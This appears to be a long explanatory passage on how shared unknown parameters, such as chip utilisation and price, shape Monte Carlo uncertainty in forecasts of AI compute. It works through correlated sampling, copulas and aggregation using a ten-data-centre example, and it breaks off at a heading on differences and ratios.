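# Uncertainty in forecasts of AI compute and capabilities that depend on a shared unknown parameter

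## Forecasts in which one unknown number drives many outputs

Most quantitative forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are calculations with a few uncertain inputs and many outputs. For example, to estimate how much computing work a group of AI data centres will do, a forecaster multiplies the number of chips in each by the chips' rated speed and by their utilisation, the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Owners seldom publish utilisation, so the forecaster guesses it, usually with a range around the guess, and uses the same guess for every data centre. An unknown quantity used to calculate two or more outputs is called a shared parameter.

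To estimate how uncertain the results are, forecasters usually have a computer pick values at random from the range and repeat the calculation thousands of times. With ten data centres, the computer can pick one utilisation per repetition and apply it to all ten, or pick a separate one for each. Both methods give the same range for any single data centre but different ranges for the ten combined. The two may differ by only one line of code, so a forecaster can easily choose one without noticing that it makes an assumption about whether real data centres share the same utilisation.

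Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the choice openly. Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, they wanted to know what share of the research computing budgets of two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went into the final training of the models they released. The companies had disclosed their budgets when they went public, but not what each model cost to train. Denain and Wu therefore calculated the cost of each model from the arithmetic that its training required, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

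cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They didn't know the utilisation or the price, so they used a range for each. In each repetition, they picked one value from each range and applied both values to all models, because they considered these "largely market- or period-level conditions". If they had picked new values for each model, an overestimate for one would often have offset an underestimate for another, and the range for a company's total would have been narrower.

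### Distributions, intervals and simulation

A probability distribution gives the probability that a quantity takes a certain value or falls within a certain range. The quantity is equally likely to be above or below the distribution's median. Forecasters normally construct a 90% interval so that 5% of the probability lies below it and 5% above it. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide for people who make measurements, uses the term "coverage interval" and advises against "confidence interval", which has another technical meaning in statistics. AI forecasters mostly write "confidence interval".

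A range is hard to interpret without the probability it covers. Denain and Wu took 15% and 35% as the 10th and 90th percentiles of utilisation in the main phase of training, so this range covers 80% of the probability. With the type of distribution they chose, the 90% interval is about 13% to 39%.

That type is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. Errors are then symmetrical in multiplication: the true value is as likely to be more than 1.5 times the median as to be less than the median divided by 1.5. This suits prices, speeds and growth factors, which cannot fall below zero and which people tend to misjudge by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. The width depends on one number, σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the logarithm. In a bell curve 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre,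 so a 90% interval that reaches a factor f either way of the median corresponds to

σ = ln(f) ÷ 1.645

For f = 1.5, this gives σ ≈ 0.246. The long upper tail makes the mean e^(σ²/2) times the median, or about 3% higher in this case.

Forecasters can't calculate the output's distribution exactly from the distributions of the inputs for most forecasting formulas, but they can approximate it with a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer samples one value for each uncertain input, calculates all the outputs, stores them, and repeats this many times. Each repetition is called a simulated world, and each sampled value is called a draw. The forecaster then takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of an output's stored values as the ends of its 90% interval.

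Two simulated worlds show how shared draws make training costs move together. In both, a model needs 10^24 FLOP and is trained on the chips that Denain and Wu assumed, which have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. In the first world, the simulation draws a utilisation of 25% and a price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, so the training costs about 2.2 million dollars. In the second, it draws 20% and 2.50 dollars, and the same training costs about 3.5 million dollars. Another model's training cost also rises from the first world to the second if it uses the same draws, but might fall if it has its own.

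Denain and Wu used 50,000 repetitions. More repetitions reduce the random noise in the percentiles, but they don't fix a wrong decision about which inputs to draw once.

### A fixed fact and real differences

The same probability curve can represent either uncertainty or variability. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) distinguishes uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, from variability, which is real difference between members of a population. The average concentration of a pollutant at a contaminated site is uncertain because it is a single number that nobody knows exactly. Body weight is variable because it differs from person to person, and it would still differ if we weighed everyone. Further measurement can sometimes reduce uncertainty, but it can only describe variability more accurately.

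Random sampling tends to make a fixed but unknown quantity look like one that fluctuates. When a computer draws 50,000 values of an industry-wide utilisation, the utilisation may still have exactly one value, which the forecaster does not know. As OIML puts it, a distribution expresses a state of knowledge about a quantity, and the reader should not take it for a table of frequencies.

When a forecast covers several units, such as data centres, chip types, quarters or models, a forecaster can check how far they share an unknown by considering how news about one unit would change the estimate for another. For example, the forecaster might learn that data centre A achieves 50% utilisation. If utilisation is a single industry-wide number, data centre B must achieve 50% too. The estimate for B should stay the same if utilisation at each data centre is unrelated to utilisation at the others. Most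 real cases presumably lie in between, where the news justifies moving the estimate for B only part of the way towards 50%.

In the intermediate case, a common component moves all units together and a separate component affects each unit alone. Standard forecasting software has long supported both. SAS's *The MODEL Procedure* describes a simulation in which each repetition uses one set of changes to the model's parameters and a separate random error for every observation. People who write their own simulations have to build in both components. EPA required an acceptable risk assessment to discuss and account for moderate to strong dependencies between inputs. OIML's procedure calls for a joint distribution, which covers several quantities at once, wherever inputs are not independent.

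### Ten data centres

In a simple example, ten data centres each have a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each rated at about 2.3 times the H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

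Sites of this size exist, such as Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has over 220,000 chips of several types, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The ten imaginary sites together have a million H100-equivalents, compared with a world total of more than 15 million in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

Utilisation here means the rate at which the chips do the arithmetic that the AI model requires, divided by their peak rate. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, defines "model FLOPs utilization" this way. Operators also use "utilisation" for the share of time in which a chip is busy. However, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a chip waiting for data from its memory can count as busy while it does little useful arithmetic.

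The forecaster in the example gives utilisation a log-normal distribution with a median of 35% and a 90% interval of about 23% to 53%, a factor of 1.5 either way. The median is a round number chosen for illustration, within the 30–50% range that Epoch AI's *Estimation* calls typical of large training runs. A factor of 1.5 is also the typical width of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales. A log-normal has no upper limit, but the probability of a value above 100% is about one in 100,000 here, which is small enough to ignore.

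For each data centre taken alone, the result follows at once. It does the work of 35,000 H100s at full rated speed, with a 90% interval from about 23,000 to 53,000. This is the marginal interval, the range of one output without regard to the others. Two readings of the forecaster's distribution are compatible with it:

- There is one unknown industry-wide utilisation, U, and every data centre delivers 100,000 × U. The simulation makes a fully shared draw, one value for all ten in each simulated world.
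- There are ten unrelated utilisations, U₁ to U₁₀, and data centre number i delivers 100,000 × Uᵢ. The simulation makes independent draws, ten values in each simulated world.

Correlation, written ρ, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Between any two data centres, ρ is 1 under the industry-wide reading and 0 under the unrelated reading.

AI developers buy similar chips, run similar software on them, and face the same limits in moving data between them. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an online forum, puts the variation in utilisation among well-documented large training runs at less than a factor of two over six years. Both points favour assuming that utilisation is roughly the same across developers, though those who publish such figures may not be typical of those who don't.

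Other figures suggest that owners differ widely. benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój*, a Polish article that relays reporting by The Information, gives about 11% for xAI and 40–46% for Meta and Google. The report is second-hand and the companies may not have measured the same thing, but if it is roughly right, xAI's figure is far outside the example's interval and those for Meta and Google are well inside it. Some problems are also specific to a site. Tom's Hardware, for example, attributes the inefficiency of Colossus 1 to its mixture of chip types.

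The spread is wide even within a single cluster. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports an average of 25.1%, plus or minus 10.9 percentage points, across 608 training jobs on H100 chips. But those jobs ranged from 8 to 5,888 chips, and much of this variation averages out in a data centre that runs hundreds of jobs, so the spread between jobs is a poor estimate of the spread between data centres.

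Even if the ten really do differ, another reason not to treat them as unrelated is that the forecaster's source for the centre of the range may be wrong for all of them. The average of 25.1% in that cluster is below Epoch AI's typical range. So is the 21% that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives for steady-state pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, on Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The same report gives 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts, so the figure depends partly on how it is measured. If 35% is too high because the industry has changed, or because the forecaster used a definition that gives higher figures, it is too high for all ten.

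### Where AI forecasts share a parameter

Utilisation is one case among many. The parameters that recur most often in forecasts of AI computing and capability are these:

- Chip prices. Epoch AI estimates what the world's AI chips cost by multiplying their number by an approximate average price for each type. An error in the price of one type affects the cost of every batch of it.
- Utilisation. When a developer names its chips and training time but not its utilisation, Epoch AI fills the gap from comparable models of the same period. One belief about what was normal in a given year can thus enter the estimates for many models.
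- Energy efficiency. To get from chips to electricity, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 1.82 for the surrounding server equipment, a ratio taken from one Nvidia server, and applies it to every model trained on more than one chip.
- Yearly growth in compute. Epoch AI has extrapolated current trends to about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If growth slows, both counts are too high.
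- Algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. Epoch AI used one estimate of it, together with trends in hardware and budgets, to work out how long a training run can sensibly last.
- Scaling exponents. In a typical scaling law, the part of a model's error that training can remove is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. With an exponent of −0.05, ten times the compute cuts that error by 11%; with −0.07, by 15%. Every future model whose performance a forecaster reads off the curve depends on the same exponent.
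- The task set on which evaluators compare models. If the tasks are tidier than the work they stand for, the scores overstate the practical ability of all models at once.

Some shared parameters look more like background assumptions than inputs. In a forecast of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI assumed that a training run would last between two and nine months, and used that range to estimate the largest possible run under each bottleneck. Uncertainty about the duration therefore affects the estimates for both electricity and chips.

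### Three meanings of "run"

The word "run" causes confusion here. EPA uses "model run" for one iteration of a Monte Carlo simulation, which adds one data point to the distribution of an output. OIML calls this a "trial", and "simulated world" above means the same thing.

Forecasters also run scenarios, in which they fix a set of assumptions, such as continued progress in both hardware and software, and execute the whole forecasting model under them. A scenario run may contain thousands of iterations.

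A single study can involve training runs, iterations and scenarios. In a training run, an AI developer uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce a model. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of every training run in their sample in each of 50,000 iterations. Repeating the analysis with a different assumption about chip prices would be another scenario.

The ambiguity of "run" matters in a sentence like "we draw utilisation once per run". If the run is an iteration, all units in a simulated world share one draw. If it is a training run, each model gets its own independent draw. If it is a scenario run, utilisation stays constant across all the iterations, so the reported interval includes no uncertainty about utilisation.

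## How simulations and other methods handle a shared parameter

A simulation of several units loops over the simulated worlds and, within each world, over the units. How much the units share depends on where in these loops the program draws the unknown parameter. The examples below again use the ten data centres, with the same median utilisation of 35%.

### Four sampling schemes

(a) With a fully shared draw, the program uses one value for every unit and every year:

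1. Draw one utilisation from the distribution.
2. Use it to calculate the output of all ten data centres in all years.
3. Store these outputs together, then start the next world.

Nuclear engineers sample a shared parameter once per iteration of a simulation when they estimate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of a plant's components. They often know the failure rate of one pump only from experience with all similar pumps. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from an electricity research institute, says they should therefore use the same sampled failure rate for every such pump in an iteration. The nuclear industry uses the term "state-of-knowledge correlation" for this dependence between estimates that rest on the same imperfectly known parameter. If the engineers have underestimated the failure rate,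 they have underestimated it for all the pumps, even if one pump's breakdown doesn't cause another's.

(b) With independent draws, each unit gets its own value:

1. For each data centre, draw a separate utilisation from the same distribution.
2. Calculate that data centre's output with its own value.
3. Store the outputs together, then start the next world.

A program can also draw one value per group of units. EPRI expects the correlation to have less effect as plants collect separate data on groups such as emergency cooling pumps and service water pumps, because each group then has its own failure rate. Similarly, a forecaster with separate evidence on two chip types could draw one utilisation value for each type.

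(c) To combine a common component with unit-specific ones, the program adds two kinds of error on the logarithmic scale:

ln Uᵢ = ln(0.35) + σ × (√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ)

Here C and Eᵢ are draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, σ is 0.246 as before, and ρ is the common component's share of the variance.

1. Draw C once.
2. Draw a separate Eᵢ for each data centre.
3. Calculate each Uᵢ from the formula, and the outputs from the Uᵢ.
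4. Store the outputs together, then start the next world.

For example, suppose ρ is 0.5 and C comes out at 1, so that utilisation is generally high in this world. A data centre with an Eᵢ of −1 then has a utilisation of exactly 35%, and one with an Eᵢ of 0.5 has about 45%. Because the shares ρ and 1 − ρ add up to 1, each data centre's interval stays at 23% to 53% whatever ρ is. Setting ρ to 1 gives a fully shared draw and setting it to 0 gives independent draws, so a forecaster can test both by changing one number in the program. Choosing ρ requires evidence about how real units differ.

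(d) Nested sampling puts the shared parameters in an outer loop and the differences between units in an inner loop:

1. Draw the shared parameters, such as the industry's median utilisation.
2. Hold them fixed and draw many units from the distribution of real differences around them.
3. Summarise the units of this world, for example by the share of them with a utilisation above 50%.
4. Return to step 1. After the last world, take percentiles of the summaries.

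The algebra can be the same as for a common component with unit-specific ones. However, the inner loop describes a population of any size, and the program summarises each world before starting the next, which keeps uncertainty separate from variability. With ρ at 0.5, about 2% of data centres have a utilisation above 50% when the industry's median is 35%. The share rises to 34% when the median is at its own 95th percentile, about 47%. A forecaster who pooled all the draws would report 7% and would not see how much that share depends on the industry's median.

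Risk assessors call this two-dimensional Monte Carlo. Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, compared it with two other methods on data from a polluted lake in the United States. The estimates of high-end risk ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.3 × 10⁻³, a factor of more than 16. Nesting doesn't explain the whole range, because the lowest estimate came from a method that also let the pollutant's concentration change over time.

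### Independent worlds and dependent units

Units within a world may depend on one another because they are parts of one calculation. Worlds should not, because the usual formulas for simulation noise treat each world as a separate piece of information. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, derives the number of iterations, n, that an analyst needs to estimate an average:

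n ≥ 4z²s² ÷ (q²m²)

In this formula m is the output's mean, s is its standard deviation, and q is the acceptable width of the interval around the estimated mean, as a fraction of that mean. For 90% confidence z is 1.645. (Latin hypercube sampling and similar designs spread the draws evenly on purpose, and need formulas of their own.)

The example's utilisation has a standard deviation of about 25% of its mean. To estimate the mean with a confidence interval that has a total width of 2%, the forecaster needs about 1,700 worlds. Deng's formula for percentiles gives about 7,300 worlds for the 95th percentile, because few worlds land near it. The forecaster needs far more for wide distributions. For a log-normal with a 90% interval that extends a factor of 10 in either direction, Deng calculates about 170,000 worlds for the mean and 237,000 for the 95th percentile.

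For a shared parameter, n is the number of worlds, however many units each world contains. A simulation with 100 worlds of 10,000 units produces a million rows of output but contains only 100 draws of an industry-wide utilisation. If W is the number of worlds and M the number of units in each, the variance of the overall average due to sampling noise is

(common variance ÷ W) + (unit-specific variance ÷ (W × M))

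Adding units reduces only the part on the right. With a fully shared utilisation and 100 worlds, the average has a standard error of 2.5%. A program that treated the million rows as independent would report 0.025%, 100 times too small. The ends of the interval are noisier than the average. The true 95th percentile is 52.5%, but with 100 draws the estimate could easily fall anywhere between about 48% and 57%. A forecaster with a fixed computing budget should therefore usually run more worlds with fewer units in each, as long as each world has enough units for its own summary.

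### Comparing two scenarios with the same random numbers

Forecasters make an exception to independence when they compare two scenarios. They pair each world in one scenario with a world in the other and use the same random numbers in both, while the pairs remain independent of one another. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, explain the benefit with the variance of a difference between two outputs, X and Y:

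Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when X and Y tend to be high together. Each output's distribution fixes its variance, but the forecaster controls the covariance. Using separate random numbers for X and Y makes the covariance zero, while using common random numbers usually makes it positive, which reduces the noise in X − Y.

Suppose every data centre in scenario B has 10% more chips than in scenario A, and the data centres within each scenario share one utilisation, U. If both scenarios use the same U, the difference between their totals is 100,000 × U. This difference averages the work of about 36,000 H100s at full rated speed, with a standard deviation of about 9,000. If each scenario draws its own U, the average difference is the same, but the standard deviation is about 134,000. The forecaster would then need about 220 times as many worlds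 to estimate the average difference with the same precision.

This works when both scenarios respond to the random numbers in the same direction. If a high draw raised the output in one scenario and lowered it in the other, the covariance would be negative and common random numbers would add noise. The program must also use each random number for the same variable in both scenarios. For example, if scenario B has an extra data centre, the program may draw an extra random number for it, and the number that set the chip price in scenario A then sets something else in B. Giving each parameter its own stream of random numbers avoids this.

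When a forecaster reports the average difference between two scenarios, using common random numbers only saves computing time. For an interval for the difference, however, using one U in both scenarios assumes that the extra chips would not change utilisation. If a larger fleet is harder to keep busy, the forecaster has to model that.

### Imposing a chosen correlation

Two different inputs, such as chip price and utilisation, may also move together without being the same quantity. Forecasters can impose a correlation between them with a copula, which describes how quantities move together separately from the distribution of each one. Perrier (2025) proposes copulas, along with Monte Carlo simulation, for modelling how the use of AI in parts of a workflow changes the overall risk. The most common type, the Gaussian copula, works as follows:

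1. Draw two values from bell curves that have the chosen correlation with each other.
2. Convert each value to its percentile on the bell curve.
3. Take the chip price at one percentile of the price distribution and the utilisation at the other percentile of the utilisation distribution.

With more inputs, the forecaster supplies a matrix with a correlation for every pair, and these correlations must be compatible. For example, if the correlation between price and utilisation is 0.9, and so is the correlation between utilisation and demand, then the correlation between price and demand must be at least 0.62. A forecaster who fills in the matrix pair by pair can easily break such limits, and the usual algorithm then stops with an error.

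The matrix often contains rank correlations, which measure whether high values of one input go with high values of another, whatever the shape of either distribution. Taking logarithms of the inputs doesn't change these correlations, which is convenient when the inputs are log-normal. Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, a simulation of how quickly AI could automate the economy, lets users set rank correlations between groups of parameters.

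Iman and Conover (1982), in *A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input variables*, proposed a method that works on draws the forecaster has already made:

1. Draw a column of values for each input separately.
2. Generate a reference table of the same size, usually from bell curves, whose columns have the chosen correlations.
3. Reorder each input's column so that its largest value stands in the row where the reference column has its largest value, its second largest where the reference has its second largest, and so on.

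The Iman-Conover method only reorders the sampled values, so each input keeps its own distribution. The resulting correlation approximately matches the target, according to SAS's *Simulate correlated variables by using the Iman-Conover transformation* (2021), but small samples can miss by a fair amount. *The Iman-Conover Method*, a guide to the statistical software package aggregate, gives an example with 20 draws of each input, where a target of 0.8 produces 0.85 and a target of 0.4 produces 0.26. Larger samples typically come very close to the target.

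The correlation between inputs doesn't determine how often they take extreme values together. With a Gaussian copula, joint extremes become rare far out in the tails, even when the correlation is fairly high. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) calls the Gaussian copula "a poor choice to model extreme events" for this reason and mentions that critics blamed it for contributing to the financial crisis of 2007. The t-copula, which risk managers often use instead, has an additional setting, its degrees of freedom, and low values make joint extremes more common.

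The table gives the probability that one input exceeds a given percentile of its distribution when the other exceeds the same percentile of its own. Both copulas have a correlation of 0.5.

| Percentile | Gaussian copula | t-copula with 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 24% | 34% |
| 99th | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9th | 5% | 26% |

Further out, the Gaussian figure falls towards zero and the other towards 25%. With a fully shared draw it is 100% at every percentile.

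A common component with unit-specific ones, as written above, is equivalent to a Gaussian copula with the same correlation between all pairs, so it also makes joint extremes rare unless ρ is close to 1. Iman and Conover's method behaves much the same when its reference table comes from bell curves, but other reference tables give different results. Three joint distributions shown in aggregate have identical individual distributions and nearly identical correlations, but look quite different when plotted.

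There is seldom enough data to tell which copula is right. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* finds that a t-copula with many degrees of freedom may be hard to distinguish from a Gaussian one at moderate correlations, and AI forecasters usually have far less data than financial analysts. Forecasters can run the forecast with both copulas. If the 90% interval hardly changes, the choice matters little for that interval, though it may still matter for the probability of an extreme outcome.

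### Alternatives to Monte Carlo simulation

Forecasters can calculate an output's standard deviation without random draws if the formula is close to linear over the range of the inputs. The output's squared standard uncertainty is

u²(y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) rᵢⱼ

Here u(xᵢ) is the standard deviation of input i, cᵢ is the change in the output per unit change in input i, for small changes, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between inputs i and j. The entries of the covariance matrix are u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) rᵢⱼ. If the inputs are uncorrelated with each other, only the terms with i = j remain.

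Training cost, for example, is proportional to price divided by utilisation, so its logarithm is exactly linear in the logarithms of the two. If each has a 90% interval of a factor of 1.5 either way and they are uncorrelated, the 90% interval for cost is a factor of about 1.8 either way. With a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a shortage of chips raises both price and utilisation, the factor falls to 1.5, since high utilisation then tends to offset a high price.

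A forecaster can represent a shared parameter as one input that affects several outputs, or as several inputs with correlations of 1. Entering ten utilisations and leaving their correlations at zero has the same effect as drawing them independently. Even with the right correlations, the formula is only approximate for strongly curved functions, and it can't give the probability of crossing a threshold unless the forecaster assumes a shape for the distribution.

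A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution for its parameters and updates it with data. Software then draws from the updated distribution, called the posterior. Each draw is a complete set of parameter values that jointly fit the data, so the forecaster should use one whole set per simulated world and calculate every output from it. This keeps the shared parameter the same across outputs and preserves correlations between parameters that nobody specified in advance. Shuffling each parameter's values separately across draws, or drawing each parameter from its own interval, destroys both. Sampling algorithms often move in small steps, so successive draws resemble each other and 10,000 of them may contain no more information than 1,000 independent ones.

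The bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the variation in the data. A program randomly picks as many observations as the dataset contains, with replacement, then refits the forecasting formula and recalculates all the outputs. It repeats this thousands of times. The outputs share the uncertainty of the fit as long as the program calculates them all from the same resampled dataset each time. The same holds when evaluators resample test tasks rather than models. If several observations come from one developer and share its errors, the program should resample whole developers. Resampling cannot reveal an error that affects the entire dataset. For example, if an analyst estimated every model's compute using the same wrong utilisation, every resampled dataset contains that mistake.

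Many forecasters present a low, a central and a high scenario. Each scenario uses one value of a parameter throughout, so all units share it fully. Scenarios can mislead when they combine several inputs. Suppose an output is the product of three independent inputs, each with a 90% interval of a factor of 1.5 either way. Setting all three to their 5th percentiles divides the central estimate by 3.4, while the output's own 5th percentile is only a factor of 2 below it. The probability of a result below the low scenario is about 0.2%, though a reader might well take it to be 5%. Changing one input at a time avoids this problem and shows which input matters most, but it doesn't give an interval for the combined uncertainty.

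### Common coding errors

A common error is to redraw a constant at each time step. A forecaster may believe that utilisation has a single unknown value for the next eight quarters but draw it inside the loop over quarters. High and low values then cancel out, and the 90% interval for the two-year average shrinks from a factor of 1.5 either way to about 1.16. The interval for each quarter is still correct, so checking the quarters one by one won't reveal the mistake. The same error occurs in a spreadsheet when someone copies a random-number formula into every column instead of referring to the original cell.

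The opposite error is to use the same utilisation value in every world, either by drawing it before the loop over worlds begins or by restarting the random-number generator with the same seed in each world. The output's interval then leaves out the uncertainty about utilisation. Similarly, if eight processors each simulate 10,000 worlds from the same seed, they produce the same 10,000 worlds eight times instead of 80,000 different ones.

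Ready-made software may offer the choice as a menu option. Deng notes that RiskSpectrum, a program for nuclear risk assessment, can sample either "events" or "parameters", and that only the latter preserves the state-of-knowledge correlation. In Deng's example of two pumps with the same uncertain failure rate, leaving out the correlation understates the average probability that both fail by a factor of three. Reordering draws by Iman and Conover's method can also break links by accident. If the program calculates costs from a column of prices and then reorders the prices, the costs no longer match them.

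Errors also arise when one model passes only marginal intervals to another. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of AI models' error rates, using models trained with around 10^24 FLOP. The fit estimates the error rate at 10^24 FLOP to within 1% (one standard deviation), and the slope, which is the fall in the logarithm for each tenfold increase in compute, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The forecast for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, three tenfold increases away, has a standard deviation of about 1.8%.

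But the line's formula contains the slope and the intercept, which is the line's height at 1 FLOP, 24 tenfold steps from the data. The intercept is therefore very uncertain, and its correlation with the slope's steepness is above 0.99. If the next model receives only the intervals for the slope and intercept and draws from them separately, the standard deviation at 10^27 FLOP rises to about 18%, which is ten times too high. Losing the dependence makes this forecast look too uncertain, whereas it makes the eight-quarter average look too certain.

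Forecasters can prevent this by passing on the covariance matrix along with the central values. The standards body ISO (2011) describes this approach and a Monte Carlo version for measurements with several outputs. It also shows how to report a joint region, such as an ellipse for two outputs, instead of separate intervals. When both models are simulations, the simplest solution is to pass on the stored draws, numbered by world, so that world 57 in the second model uses the price, utilisation and slope from world 57 in the first.

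## Effects on totals, averages, differences and ratios

When a forecaster adds up several uncertain outputs, some of the errors may cancel. How much they cancel depends on the correlation between them. Suppose there are n units, each unit's output has a standard deviation of s, and any two outputs have a correlation of ρ. (Here s is in units of output, whereas σ above is the standard deviation of a logarithm.) The variance of the total is the sum of each unit's variance, s², and the covariance of each unit with each other unit, ρs². There are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so

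Var(total) = ns² + n(n − 1)ρs² = ns²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose a forecaster adds up n units whose errors each have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The total has a standard deviation of √n × s if ρ is 0 and n × s if ρ is 1. The total grows in proportion to n, so independent errors become a smaller percentage of it as the forecaster adds units, while fully shared errors remain the same percentage. The average of the units has the same percentage uncertainty as their total. The mean of the total is the sum of the units' means, whatever ρ is.

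Harris (2023), in *One Number to Correlate Them All*, discusses the same problem for the costs of large projects, where a single cause, such as a budget constraint that delays the whole project, can affect every part.

In an example from the measurement committee JCGM (2008), a technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm (one standard deviation), and connects the ten in series. If the standard is off by 0.1 ohm, all ten are off by the same amount, so their total resistance is uncertain by 1 ohm. The formula for independent errors gives 0.32 ohm, which is too small by a factor of √10.

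### The ten data centres together

Each of the ten data centres has a mean output equal to that of about 36,000 H100s running at full rated speed, with a median of 35,000 and a standard deviation of about 9,000. The mean total for all ten is about 361,000.

If the draws are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √10 times 9,000, or about 29,000, and the 90% interval is about ±13%. If the draw is fully shared, the total is a million times U, so it is still uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way. If ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 67,000 and the interval is about ±30%, closer to the fully shared result than to the independent one.

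Using a fully shared draw instead of independent draws has little effect on the median total, which falls from about 360,000 to 350,000. But it raises the probability that the total exceeds 450,000 from about 0.2% to 15%.

GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements*, a guide from the US government's audit office, shows the same pattern in a simulation of the cost of building airframes. Adding a correlation of 0.9 between related cost elements moved the median only from 2.611 to 2.612 billion dollars, but raised the 80th percentile by 24 million dollars, less than 1% of the total. In the data centre example, the 80th percentile is 12% higher with a fully shared draw than with independent draws. The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the parts are and how many of them are related.

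GAO considers the narrower distribution wrong when a common cause, such as the contractor's productivity, affects the parts, because the simulation then cancels errors that would not cancel in a real project.

### The effective number of units

Another way to express the effect of correlation is to ask how many independent units would give an equally precise average. The average of n correlated units has a variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n, while the average of k independent units has a variance of s² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of units:

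k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten data centres with ρ at 0.5, k is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. As n grows, k approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, so with ρ at 0.5 even a thousand data centres are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

| ρ | Effective number of 10 sites | Effective number of 100 sites | 90% interval for the total of 10 sites (H100s at full rated speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 316,000–410,000 |
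| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 300,000–428,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 263,000–479,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 233,000–525,000 |

The intervals use a log-normal approximation for the total. As in the sampling formula above, ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of utilisation. The correlation between the outputs themselves is slightly lower, 0.49 instead of 0.5, which makes almost no difference.

When ρ is 0.5, going from ten data centres to a hundred narrows the interval for the total only from about ±30% to ±29%. A forecaster who wants a more precise total would do better to look for evidence on the common component than to add more sites of the same kind.

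Even a small correlation matters when there are many units. Assuming independence understates the standard deviation of the total by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.1, this factor is 1.4 for ten units, 3.3 for a hundred and 10 for a thousand. A correlation that is reasonable to ignore in a small sample may account for most of the uncertainty in a forecast for a whole industry.

Two examples from the risk-analysis company Vose Software show that a model should sometimes draw a separate value for each item and sometimes use one draw for all of them. In *Aggregate distributions introduction*, a modeller wants the sum of 1,000 independent random quantities but draws one value and multiplies it by 1,000. This gives the correct mean but a standard deviation about 32 times too large. In *Adding correlation in aggregate calculations*, a railway company plans to buy 127,000 wooden sleepers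 at an uncertain timber price. If it buys all the timber at once, every sleeper has the same price, so multiplying one draw by 127,000 is correct. The total cost then has a standard deviation of about 218,000 dollars. Drawing a separate price for each sleeper would wrongly reduce it to about 600 dollars.

The limit of 1/ρ applies when every pair of units has the same correlation. It is higher when the units fall into unrelated groups. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Aggregation and Dependency* assumed, for estimates of undiscovered oil and gas, a correlation of 0.5 between provinces in the same region and none between regions. Each region could then count as at most two independent provinces of equal uncertainty, but each new region added to the effective number. If the ten data centres formed two unrelated groups of five, with ρ at 0.5 within each group, they would count as 3.3 independent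 sites instead of 1.8.

Unequal sizes lower the effective number even when the errors are independent. For example, if one data centre had half of the total capacity and nine others shared the rest equally, the ten would count as only 3.6 equal sites. Errors at the nine smaller sites would largely cancel one another, but they would offset little of an error at the large one.

*Aggregation methodology for the circum-arctic resource appraisal* (2010) combines estimates of undiscovered oil and gas for 48 areas, using correlations that geologists judged for each pair of areas. It finds that assuming total independence makes the range for the sum too narrow, while assuming total dependence makes it too broad.

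A forecaster can also reduce the correlation by learning about the common component. *Analytical and Approximate Variance of Total Project Cost* finds that assuming independence considerably understates the variance of construction costs. But in simulated data that included the effect of professional judgement, the assumption worked reasonably well because the judgement removed most of the correlation. Presumably, an estimator who knows that a project will be expensive raises the estimates for all its items, and the remaining errors are mostly specific to each item.

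Learning the industry's median utilisation would have a similar effect in the data centre example. If ρ is initially 0.5, the interval for the total would shrink from about ±30% to ±9%. The interval for a single site would shrink much less, from a factor of 1.5 either way to about 1.33, because half of the variance for a single site is specific to it.

### Differences and ratios

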